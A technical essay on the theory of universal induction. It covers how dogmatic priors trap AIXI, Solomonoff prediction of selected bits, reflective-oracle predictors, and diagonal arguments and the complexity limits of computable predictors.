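This theorem applies to the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a simple example that is not from Leike and Hutter's paper. The policy π that always guesses 0 is right at every odd step and wrong at every even step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its true value is 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 before an odd step and 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47 before an even one.

Suppose the true environment, which prints the alternating sequence and rewards correct guesses, has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰ in the original mixture ξ. It predicts everything the agent observes, so its weight never falls. The value of always guessing 0 under ξ is therefore never below 2⁻¹⁰ × 0.47, or about 0.00046. Choosing ε = 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, satisfies the condition of the theorem at every step. AIXI with this prior always guesses 0 and is wrong at every second step forever.

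AIXI can do this even while it predicts the symbols accurately. If it sees each symbol after guessing, its mixture soon assigns a probability close to 1 that the next symbol in an even position will be a 1. It still guesses 0 because it expects to lose all future reward if it guesses 1.

This prior can come from a change of machine much like the one that made a predictor expect a 1 after ten alternating bits. If a program starts with 0, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would, but gives no more reward after the first guess of 1. If a program starts with a 1 and twelve 0s, the new machine runs the rest unchanged, so every old program still works with 13 extra bits. If all of a predictor's programs grew by 13 bits, its limit on this sequence would rise from 10 errors to 23, while AIXI's errors never end. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

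The outcome depends on the horizon. Suppose the agent has learned the alternating pattern and the next symbol is a 1. The agent considers only two hypotheses: that its guesses are harmless (probability 0.1), and that its first guess of 1 ends all reward (probability 0.9).

| Horizon in steps | Best expected total after guessing 0 now | Best expected total after guessing 1 now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
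| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 |

With a horizon of one, the agent guesses 1, because a guess of 0 is certain to earn nothing at this step and a guess of 1 has at least a small chance of a reward. The guess succeeds, which refutes the hypothesis of ruin, and the agent predicts perfectly from then on. With a horizon of two, the agent also counts the point it expects to earn at the next step by guessing 0, so it does not risk guessing 1. If it discounts future rewards instead, it avoids the risk whenever γ is greater than 1/9.

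The same happens with the full mixture. For a horizon of one, the value of guessing 0 is the probability that this guess earns a reward now. Before even-numbered steps this probability falls towards zero, so the condition of Leike and Hutter's theorem eventually fails. Hutter's exponential bound still holds, because it requires only that the true environment have positive weight. Here that weight is 2⁻²³, so AIXI makes at most 2²³ errors, or about 8.4 million.

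For longer horizons, no bound that depends on K(z) alone can hold for every universal machine, so the answer to the question from 2009 is no unless one restricts the machine. This does not refute the conjecture for a horizon of one, because the dogmatic prior then causes only a finite number of errors.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes AIXI indifferent between all actions if AIXI has a finite lifetime of m steps. When there are two possible actions, the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask. If bit t of the mask is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action at step t with the other action before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks are equally likely, so each action is as likely to be swapped as not, and the expected results are the same whatever the agent does.

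In a prediction task, AIXI's guesses then depend only on how it breaks ties. If it chooses 0 whenever two guesses are equally good, it will be wrong at every step of the sequence 1111… until the end of its life, even with a horizon of one. These errors are compatible with Hutter's bound, which is greater than 2ᵐ because every program on this machine is longer than m bits.

Leike and Hutter regard the machine as unnatural for the same reason. Extending AIXI's lifetime without changing the machine also removes the effect. They point out that the Solomonoff predictor has a similar weakness, since its error bound gives no guarantee for the first m symbols if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits. The dogmatic prior is more damaging to AIXI because its effect can last forever and requires only a few extra bits.

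### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to allow only passive hypotheses, which rules out the hypothesis that a guess of 1 leads to ruin. AIXI then reduces to the Solomonoff predictor, as Hutter notes, and again makes at most K(z) errors on a fixed sequence. However, someone has to know in advance that the environment is passive. If it is not, the agent cannot learn how its actions change what it sees, however much evidence it collects.

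A less drastic remedy is to allow active environments but choose a class that has a *self-optimising* policy, Hutter's term for a policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that the agent that maximises expected reward under a Bayes mixture over such a class is also self-optimising.

The proof compares the Bayesian agent with the policy known to exist. A policy's shortfall in an environment is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. The agent maximises the weighted average of its rewards over all the environments, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than that of any other policy. No single environment can contribute more than the whole average, so the agent's shortfall in an environment of weight w is at most 1/w times the other policy's weighted average shortfall.

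Suppose some policy never loses more than 10 points in any environment of the class. The Bayesian agent then loses at most 10,240 points in an environment with a weight of 1/1,024. With weights based on program length, the factor 1/w grows exponentially with the environment's complexity, as does the bound for a horizon of one. But the limit on the total loss does not grow with the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

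Hutter's examples of suitable classes include prediction problems, bandits, repeated games, and Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to any state. Ryabko and Hutter's value-stable environments also qualify if one can number them. An agent can therefore use the same mixture for prediction and many active tasks.

The dogmatic prior does not meet the condition. On the alternating sequence, if guessing 1 is harmless, a policy has to guess 1 at some point to approach the best average reward, but if the first guess of 1 ends all reward, it must never guess 1. The two environments look the same until the agent guesses 1, so no policy succeeds in both. To use the theorem, the designer has to exclude one of them, but the class of all computable environments contains both. Even for a suitable class, the theorem guarantees only that the average reward converges, so the total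 number of errors could still grow with the square root of the number of steps.

AIXI can also keep its universal mixture and explore more than its expected reward justifies. Leike and Hutter mention adding a separate exploration component and using optimism, which here means giving favourable hypotheses more influence over the choice of action. On the alternating sequence, a single exploratory guess of 1 is enough. At an even step, the guess earns a reward that is impossible under ν. At an odd step it earns nothing, as ν predicts, but under ν the agent then has no reward left to lose, and its next correct guess refutes ν.

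The agent cannot know in advance that one guess will be enough. Another prior might predict that rewards stop for a thousand steps after a departure from π and only then return, so the agent would need to persist much longer to refute it. If the agent stops exploring, some prior may mislead it afterwards.

If the agent never stops exploring, its errors no longer have a finite limit. Suppose it makes a random guess at step t with probability 1/t. In a million steps it makes about 14 guesses, and if it would otherwise have been right every time, about seven of them are errors. The average number of these errors per step goes to zero, but the total grows without limit. All of them are unnecessary for an agent that knows the environment is passive and sees every symbol. In an environment where one wrong action really does end all reward, exploration causes the permanent loss of reward that the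 dogmatic prior falsely predicts here.

### What AIXI inherits from Solomonoff

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI "inherits the optimality guarantees from Solomonoff Induction". They describe these guarantees as the lowest cumulative prediction error and the fewest mistakes, on average over all computable environments.

This is correct for the predictions that AIXI's mixture makes about the results of its actions, but not for the guesses that AIXI makes as actions. On the alternating sequence with a dogmatic prior, the inherited guarantee holds throughout and AIXI correctly predicts both the symbols and its own rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, but half its guesses are wrong.

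Genewein and colleagues also state that AIXI does not obtain the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This too remains true with a dogmatic prior. In the example, the environment that punishes a guess of 1 starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the combined weight of the mixture's two parts, so always guessing 0 is the best policy under this prior. It may be a very poor policy under a prior based on another universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible expected reward under any other universal mixture.

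Hutter proved that AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property if the class contains all computable environments, so the guarantee means very little. Even a policy that always guesses 0 is Pareto optimal. For any policy, the class includes environments that reward it and punish departures from it, so no other policy can match it in every environment.

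Hutter makes a broader claim in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, where he summarizes *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook he wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. He describes AIXI as an agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments". This is too strong as a claim about all computable environments, because Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not become optimal in all of them, as Leike and Hutter report. The bibliography also describes Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning by exhaustive search. Self-AIXI provably converges to AIXI, but this gives no reason to expect it to escape a bad prior.

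Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. If the prior is dogmatic, the kind of data matters more than the amount. A million more steps of always guessing 0 would not change the weights of ν and ξ, but a record of one correct guess of 1 would refute ν.

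## A sequence of which only some symbols can be predicted

In the sequence 00 11 11 00 11 00 …, every bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, while the bits in odd positions can be anything. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits. They ask whether the Solomonoff predictor learns this too, a question Hutter first raised in 2004.

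The convergence theorem requires a program that computes the probabilities of the whole sequence. Such a program exists if the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin. But the odd bits may instead encode photographs, or an opponent may pick them to mislead the predictor. There may then be no computable true distribution. In that case K(μ) and the error bound are undefined, so the theorem does not establish whether the predictor learns the even bits, although the rule for them is very short.

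### Why dominance is not enough

The predictor's list does include the hypothesis that the odd bits are fair coin tosses and the even bits are copies. This hypothesis gives the first n pairs of any sequence that obeys the rule a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and by dominance M gives them at least a fixed fraction of that. But this sets a lower bound only on the product of M's probabilities for the odd and even bits together. If the odd bits have some regularity of their own and M gives each of them a probability of 0.9, M could give every even bit a probability of only 0.56 and still satisfy the bound, because 0.9 × 0.56 is slightly more than 1/2.

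A better hypothesis to compare with M would copy on the even bits and use M's own probabilities on the odd bits. The probabilities for the odd bits would then cancel, so if M dominated this hypothesis, the product of M's probabilities for the even bits could never fall below some positive constant, and M's total error on them would be limited. But this hypothesis is not on the list, because the list contains only hypotheses that a computer can approximate from below, and M's predictions, unlike M itself, cannot be approximated this way.

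### The missing probability

*Normalisation* makes up for the probability that M loses to programs that print a string x and then nothing more. It divides by the sum of the two continuations:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

In the example with six programs, this changes the probabilities of the two possible bits after 01 from 8/15 and 3/15 to 8/11 and 3/11.

Solomonoff used and defended the normalised version, but most later researchers have used the unnormalised one for technical convenience. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that normalisation never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance and the convergence theorem still hold. The choice had seldom mattered before 2011, when Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor always succeeds on the even bits and the unnormalised one can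 fail.

M fails if, on some sequence that obeys the copying rule, its probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The proof first finds a string z such that M assigns almost no probability to z followed by either bit. For a chosen number n, a program starts with the empty string and computes better and better lower estimates of M. Whenever it finds that adding a particular bit would give a string with a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, it adds the other bit instead. Each addition rules out more than 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, which is at most 1, so the program adds fewer than 2ⁿ bits. The final string is z, and neither z0 nor z1 has a probability above 2⁻ⁿ.

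The string z is much more probable than its two continuations together, because a program can print z given only n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to encode. For n = 20, ignoring constant factors, z has a probability of about 2⁻⁹, while the continuations together have at most 2⁻¹⁹. So at most about a thousandth of z's probability comes from programs that print another bit. The rest comes from programs that print nothing after z, like the one that constructed it, which goes on searching forever.

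Lattimore and colleagues then join many such strings end to end, with n growing fast enough to outweigh the effect of everything before it. They write every bit twice, so that the sequence obeys the copying rule. Any program that stops printing after z can be converted into one that prints the doubled string and stops just before the last copy. So M still assigns at least a fixed share of its probability, before infinitely many even bits, to the possibility that nothing follows.

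Leike and Hutter use this result to show that no computer can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, the comparison hypothesis that follows M on the odd bits would be on the list, and M would have to learn the even bits of every such sequence.

The failure does not affect which bit is more probable under M. Normalisation preserves the ratio between the two probabilities, so an agent that guesses the more probable bit makes the same guesses with or without it. The same is true of any choice based on a table of losses. The difference matters only to someone who needs the probability itself, for example to state how certain a forecast is.

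### Why the normalised predictor succeeds

The positive theorem covers every computable deterministic rule that, given the string seen so far, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are correct, then the normalised probability of the bits it predicts converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

To prove this, let x be the string before a bit that the rule specifies, and consider the programs that print x followed by the wrong bit. These programs first break the rule at that bit. Because the rule is computable, we can check each program's output bit by bit and halt the program as soon as it breaks the rule. Each modified program prints a single finite string and stops.

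Let m(z) be the probability that a random program prints exactly z and stops, which is 2^−K(z) up to a constant factor. Let y be x followed by the right bit, and y′ be x followed by the wrong bit. The conversion shows that M(y′) is at most a constant times m(y′). Flipping the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so m(y′) is within a constant factor of m(y). The odds of the wrong bit against the right one, M(y′)/M(y), are therefore at most a constant times m(y)/M(y).

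The remaining step is to show that this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence. Consider a sequence of zeros. M gives any number of zeros at least a fixed positive probability, because one short program prints zeros forever. But a program that stops can do so at only one length, so the probability of stopping after exactly n zeros must tend to zero as n grows. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved the general result in 2010 but did not publish it. *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes …* (Andreev and Kumok, 2014) shows that the ratios can tend to zero so slowly that their sum is infinite.

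The proof compares only the probability of the right next bit with that of the wrong one. Programs that stop after x contribute to neither, so the proof does not limit the missing probability. The theorem therefore needs normalisation.

The rule must also reach a decision at every point of the actual sequence, though it may decide to abstain. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules that may abstain by computing forever, but they left that case open. They also left open how quickly the errors shrink and whether the predictor learns rules that give probabilities instead of definite bits.

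### How quickly the errors shrink

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, answered the question about speed. For each bit that the rule selects, they define the error as the normalised probability of the wrong bit. (They suspect that the unnormalised predictor fails for some versions of M but not for others.) On a fully computable sequence, the errors add up to at most about K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the sequence. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for a similar bound that used the complexity of the rule instead.

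No such bound exists. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for the copying rule, there is a sequence on which the errors in the first N bits add up to at least a constant times log N / log log N, for infinitely many N. The total is therefore infinite, though it may grow very slowly. But if one raises each error to a power γ greater than 1, the total is always finite. For a rule with a program of k bits, it is at most a constant times

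k^(2γ) · 2^(γk)

The errors 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … behave in a similar way. They have an infinite sum, while their squares add up to about 0.64.

The proofs use a game between Alice and Bob on the tree of all binary strings. Alice places weights on the strings, up to a total of 1. Bob sends one unit of flow from the empty string, dividing it between the two continuations of each string or holding some back. Both players may later increase their numbers but never reduce them. Alice wins if the sum of (weight/flow)^γ over the strings along some path exceeds a fixed limit s.

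Alice's weights represent the programs that break the rule at each point, and Bob's flow represents a hypothesis on the predictor's list. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, M dominates the resulting hypothesis, so the limit s gives a bound on M's errors.

With γ = 1 and s = 1, Bob could win if he knew all of Alice's weights in advance, by dividing his flow in proportion to the weights further down, but without that knowledge he loses. Alice first places 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. To keep the sum of the two ratios from exceeding 1, Bob must send at least 1/2 to 0. If he sends more, less than 1/2 is left for 1, and Alice wins by placing a weight of 1/2 there. If he sends exactly 1/2, he must pass all of it on to 00. Alice then places 1/2 on 01. Even if Bob now sends the rest of his flow to 01, the ratios are 1/4 at 0 and 1 at 01, which sum to 5/4.

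Bob has the same problem as anyone who approximates M from below, since programs produce their output only gradually. But he can win for any γ above 1 if s is large enough. He waits until too many ratios on one path are large, then sends just enough flow down that path to correct this. At most 3 ratios on a path can then exceed 1/2, at most 23 can exceed 1/4, and at most 95 can exceed 1/8. As the threshold falls further, each halving little more than doubles the limit. The sum of the ratios can therefore grow without end, while the sum of any higher power stays finite. The same strategy shows that m(y)/M(y) tends to zero along every sequence, which proves the unpublished result from 2010.

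How an agent turns probabilities into guesses now matters. If it guesses the more probable bit, it is wrong only when e is at least 1/2, so each wrong guess adds at least 1/4 to the sum of the squared errors. That sum is finite, so the agent makes only finitely many wrong guesses on the bits that the rule names. If it instead guesses each bit at random with the predictor's probabilities, its expected number of wrong guesses on those bits is the sum of e over them, which can be infinite.

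Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply their result to the old problem of whether the sun will always rise. Let each 0 stand for a sunrise. After a long run of zeros, the Solomonoff predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to zeros continuing forever. Suppose that an unrelated bit comes before each sunrise, for example from a black box that prints one bit a day. The predictor's probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow still tends to zero. But for some outputs of the box, the product of the predictor's daily sunrise probabilities, starting from any day, is 0. In that sense, it always predicts that the sun will fail to rise on some future day. Such outputs are very unusual, because the set of them has probability zero under every computable distribution.

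### A predictor whose forecasts other hypotheses can use

The comparison that fails for M works for some computable mixtures. The forum post *subsequence induction draft* describes a mixture of time-limited programs that may each abstain on any bit. When a program abstains, the mixture treats it as if it had given the mixture's own probability, so the program's weight does not change. Researchers in online learning call such programs *sleeping experts*.

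For example, suppose a mixture contains two programs. The first starts with a weight of 3/4 and always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The second starts with a weight of 1/4. It does the same for odd bits, but predicts with certainty that each even bit will repeat the bit before it. Odd bits leave the weights unchanged. Each even bit doubles the odds in favour of the second program, so its weight rises from 0.25 to 0.4, 0.57 and 0.73 over the first three pairs. The product of the mixture's probabilities for the even bits never falls below 1/4, whatever the odd bits are.

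This is possible because a computer can calculate the mixture's probabilities and pass them to the program that abstains. A universal predictor needs a stronger device, the *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. The oracle answers whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is above or below a given threshold, even if the program calls the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

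The random answers prevent contradictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "liar" program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, any definite answer would be false. The oracle must therefore answer yes or no with equal probability, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes reflective oracles that a computer can approximate in the limit, although the remaining error at any given step is unknown.

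*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a list of all the distributions that programs with access to a reflective oracle can produce. The oracle determines how any missing probability is divided between the two bits, so every hypothesis on the list is a proper probability distribution. One predictor on the list dominates all the others, which can use its forecasts.

The hypothesis that copies on the even bits and follows the predictor on the odd ones is therefore on the list, and the simple dominance argument works. If p is the predictor's probability for the correct even bit, the values of ln(1/p) add up to at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the complexity of the rule and C is a constant. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), the sum of the errors 1 − p has the same bound, which grows linearly with K, whereas for the ordinary predictor the sum can be infinite.

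Kusum's main theorem also covers *stochastic rules*, which give the probability of the next bit or a range for it. Suppose a rule requires the probability of a 1 to be between 0.7 and 0.9 at certain points. The comparison hypothesis takes the predictor's forecast and moves it to the nearest permitted value, so 0.5 becomes 0.7, while 0.8 stays the same. Kusum proves that the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted ranges is at most

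½ · (K + C) · ln 2

where K is now the complexity of the program that computes the ranges. This has the same form as Solomonoff's bound for whole sequences, but it holds however the other bits arise. If the rule gives a single probability each time, the forecasts converge to it with probability 1. For the ordinary predictor, the question that Lattimore and colleagues asked about stochastic rules remains open.

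*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had already used a different kind of forecaster to achieve convergence for a wider class of partial descriptions. This forecaster sets its probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no gambler on a given list can make an unlimited profit. Some of these gamblers would profit if the forecasts kept violating any partial description that is true of the sequence and belongs to a countable list. Besides descriptions of selected positions, that list can include ones that specify, for instance, only that the next symbol is an odd number.

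### Inputs and labels

A classification task produces a sequence of this kind. A program that learns to read handwriting might receive a picture of a letter, guess the letter, see the correct answer and then receive the next picture. The pictures are the inputs and the correct answers are the labels. If one writes them in a single sequence,

x₁ f(x₁) x₂ f(x₂) x₃ f(x₃) …

then the rule f determines the labels, while the inputs can be anything. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of distinguishing black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is fairly simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex, and it isn't even clear what "realistic" should mean.

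For an agent, this is a prediction task in which every guess at an input symbol earns 0 and a guess at a label earns the usual 0 or 1. The earlier argument for the greedy choice still applies, because the rewards may change from step to step as long as the agent knows them in advance. The agent's guesses do not affect the inputs, and it sees the correct label after each guess, so it should always guess the more probable label. It can lose almost no reward even if it predicts none of the pictures correctly.

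The general bound for selected bits applies, but it grows exponentially with the length of the rule. For classification, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better one. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a program of k bits computes f within a fixed computable time limit. The sum of the errors on the labels, each raised to the power γ, is then at most a constant times

k^(1+γ) · (log k)^(2γ)

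With γ = 2, increasing k from 20 to 40 multiplies this bound by about 18 and the general bound by about 18 trillion.

The improvement comes from an idea in the *halving algorithm*, which learns from a finite list of rules by guessing the label that most of the remaining rules give. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, as in a mixture of equally weighted sequences, so with seven rules the algorithm makes at most two errors.

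Bauwens and Kuznetsov use the same majority votes to sort all histories into groups. The first group contains the histories in which every label agrees with the majority of the rules. A history moves to the next group whenever a label goes against the majority of the rules that still fit. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so k groups are enough. Bob can play a separate game in each group and divide his flow among k games instead of almost 2ᵏ. This works because all classifiers predict at the same positions. With general rules, one rule may predict a bit on which another abstains, so a majority vote no longer sorts the histories this way. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for such rules.

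Even for classification, the sum of the errors themselves can be infinite. This can happen with a rule as simple as giving every input the label 0, if the inputs are misleading enough.

A predictor that knows in advance which symbols are inputs can avoid this. It does not need to assign any probability to the inputs. Instead, each of its hypotheses gives probabilities only to the labels, given the inputs so far. The standard proof from dominance then works, because the inputs never enter the product of probabilities. For a rule of complexity k, the errors add up to at most

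k ln 2 + a constant

and the bound holds even without normalisation. For k = 100, the errors add up to at most about 69, apart from the constant. Each wrong guess requires an error of at least 1/2, so the agent makes at most about 139 wrong guesses, plus twice the constant.

AIXI's mixture treats the agent's actions like these inputs, as Bauwens and Kuznetsov note, and never has to predict them. In a classification task, however, the inputs are part of AIXI's percepts, so the mixture has to predict them. To get the better bound, a designer has to tell the agent which symbols are inputs. The designer also has to tell it that its guesses affect neither the inputs nor the labels. Otherwise, a dogmatic prior could still keep it from giving the label it knows to be correct.

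## A sequence computed so as to defeat a given predictor

The Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Every predictor that a computer can run fails completely on some computable sequence, and one can construct that sequence from the predictor's program.

### The diagonal sequence

Let p be a program that takes any string of bits and returns a guess at the next bit. Run p on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess. Then run p on that one bit, write down the opposite again, and continue in the same way:

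xₜ = 1 − p(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

An agent that guesses with p is wrong at every step of this sequence and never earns a reward. If p returns probabilities instead of guesses, one chooses the less probable bit at each step, so p never gives the true bit a probability above 1/2. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*, after Georg Cantor's method of changing every digit on the diagonal of an infinite table.

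| Predictor (guessing 0 if it has no preference) | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1111111… |
| Guess the last bit | 1010101… |
| Guess the bit that has most often followed the last bit | 110 1100 1100 1100 … |

These sequences are all easy for other predictors. The third soon settles into the same repeating pattern that a context tree learned earlier by looking two bits back, yet the predictor in the table gets every bit of it wrong.

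A program for the diagonal sequence can consist of a copy of p and a short loop that outputs the opposite of each guess. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c, where the constant c is the same for every predictor. So the Solomonoff predictor makes at most about K(p) + c errors on this sequence, which p predicts wrongly at every step.

The diagonal sequence is a passive environment. The program that computes it runs its own copy of p and never reads the agent's guesses, so the code of p determines every bit before the agent makes its first guess. Another agent would face the same bits and could predict them all. An opponent who waits for each guess and then chooses the other bit would be an active environment. An agent that uses p cannot tell the two environments apart, because it never makes a guess that differs from p's. Such a guess would earn a point on the diagonal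 sequence but none against the opponent.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Rudolf Carnap was trying to define a "degree of confirmation", a number that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *'Degree of Confirmation' and Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1963) gave a diagonal argument that no such definition could be adequate.

*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2017) reconstructs the argument from two conditions on a prediction method. First, if a sequence follows any computable pattern, the probability the method gives to the correct next symbol must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, one must be able to compute how many more symbols of the pattern will bring that probability above 1/2. The second condition is weaker than requiring the probabilities to be computable, so Putnam's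 sequence differs slightly from the one above. It has zeros until the probability of another 0 exceeds 1/2, then a 1, then more zeros until that probability exceeds 1/2 again, then another 1, and so on. The sequence is computable, but the method favours the wrong bit infinitely often.

Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that observations come in an order. For ordered observations, he wanted to consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam's example was a sequence with red objects at the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap answered that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". Carnap's restriction would also exclude the earlier sequence in which each run of ones is as long as the run of zeros before it.

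Putnam thought scientists can do what no confirmation function can. They propose hypotheses and predict with the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. But the method depends on an outside source of hypotheses. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, so a source that supplies all of them cannot be computable. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked in 1994 why Carnap's methods should not be given such a source too. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayes mixture over the same hypotheses would also learn the true one, so the diagonal argument limits all methods equally.

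### How complex a good predictor must be

A predictor might fail on the sequence computed to defeat it and still learn every sequence of moderate complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that such a predictor exists but cannot be simple.

In Legg's definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more errors after some point. It may use unlimited time and memory. Let Pₙ be the set of computable predictors that learn every computable sequence of complexity at most n. Legg's first two results are that:

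- for every n, at least one predictor in Pₙ has a complexity of at most n + O(log n);
- for every n, every predictor in Pₙ has a complexity of at least n − c, where c does not depend on n.

The lower limit follows from the diagonal argument. A predictor p in Pₙ does not learn its own diagonal sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must exceed n. That complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must exceed n − c. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex its beginning.

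To prove the upper limit, Legg constructs a predictor that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side. Some of them will stop printing, and there is no general way to tell which, so the predictor has the number h of programs that print forever built in. To predict the next bit after k bits, it waits until h programs have printed k + 1 bits, then follows the first of them that agrees with the data. When k is large enough, only the h endless programs have printed that much, and the predictor settles on a correct one. Writing down h takes about n bits, which is almost all of the predictor's complexity.

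Legg's third result applies to any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "p is in Pₙ" and proves no false ones. For each such system, there is a number m such that the system cannot prove any statement of this form with n > m. Otherwise, for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through the system's proofs until it found one showing that some predictor p is in Pₙ, and then print p. Apart from a fixed number of bits, this program needs only a description of n, which takes on the order of log n bits. The complexity of p would then be of that order, but every predictor in Pₙ has a complexity of at least n − c, which is a contradiction for large n.

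Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. His construction shows that Pₙ is never empty, but beyond m nobody can prove in the system which value of h is right.

Legg extends these conclusions to reinforcement learning, because an agent that chooses actions for their future rewards must predict those rewards. Very powerful computable reinforcement learners must therefore be complex, and researchers cannot discover extremely powerful ones through mathematics alone. He expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

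The sequences behind these limits are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds the first whose output matches the bits seen so far, and predicts that program's next bit. The result also holds with any faster-growing computable function in place of 2ⁿ. The theorems therefore do not rule out a simple predictor that, given enough time, learns every sequence a realistic process could produce.

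Real predictors also have limited time, and a sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute than their guesses can defeat them. Hutter showed that AIXI*tl*, his computable version of AIXI, is more intelligent by his measure than every other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action. AIXI*tl* itself needs on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. A diagonal sequence could defeat it, but a program that predicted that sequence by running AIXI*tl* would take about as long as AIXI*tl* does. That exceeds the limit of t steps, so Hutter's guarantee does not cover the program.

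### How the Solomonoff predictor escapes

The diagonal construction fails against the Solomonoff predictor because no program can always determine to which bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. A program can use its current estimate of which bit is less likely, but that estimate may later reverse. A diagonal sequence exists mathematically, but no program can compute it.

Because Solomonoff induction is incomputable, people can use only computable approximations of it, and each approximation has its own diagonal sequence. Allowing an approximation more steps per symbol does not remove the problem, although it may make the diagonal sequence slower to compute.

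Sterkenburg examines whether the Solomonoff predictor M could nevertheless be the best possible method, in the sense that it succeeds whenever any method does. A strong argument for this is that, by dominance, M's code length on any sequence, computable or not, exceeds that of any hypothesis ν on its list by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, where w(ν) is the starting weight of ν. If the hypotheses on the list, which include M itself, represented all possible methods of prediction, M would be a universal method.

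Sterkenburg objects that a method must produce predictions, which are ratios of M's values, and that no computer can approximate these ratios from below. If a computer could, it could also compute Putnam's sequence of zeros and occasional ones for this predictor, and the predictor would then fail to converge on a computable sequence.

A computer can approximate the predictions with estimates that rise and fall before settling. But if methods of this kind are acceptable, they also count as competitors, and a diagonal argument shows that none of them can learn every sequence that the others can. The same happens at each higher level of incomputability. Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands" and, in *Universal Prediction* (2018), that Solomonoff's definition does not describe a universal prediction method.

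### The dispute over an incomputable standard

One can still value the predictor's success on all computable sequences without claiming that it is the best possible method. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that this class is important because it includes essentially any conceivable natural environment, since a precise description of a process can be turned into an algorithm. Sterkenburg finds it hard to judge whether nature is computable. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Sterkenburg also asks why, if the method need not be computable, one should use M rather than a mixture over only the computable distributions, which would learn them all and lose no probability to programs that stop.

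Sterkenburg also objects to treating Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard for practical methods, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it for a suitable universal machine and time limit. One can design the machine so that it runs only the chosen predictor within the limit. Without a reason to prefer one machine, the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether that advice needed so much mathematics.

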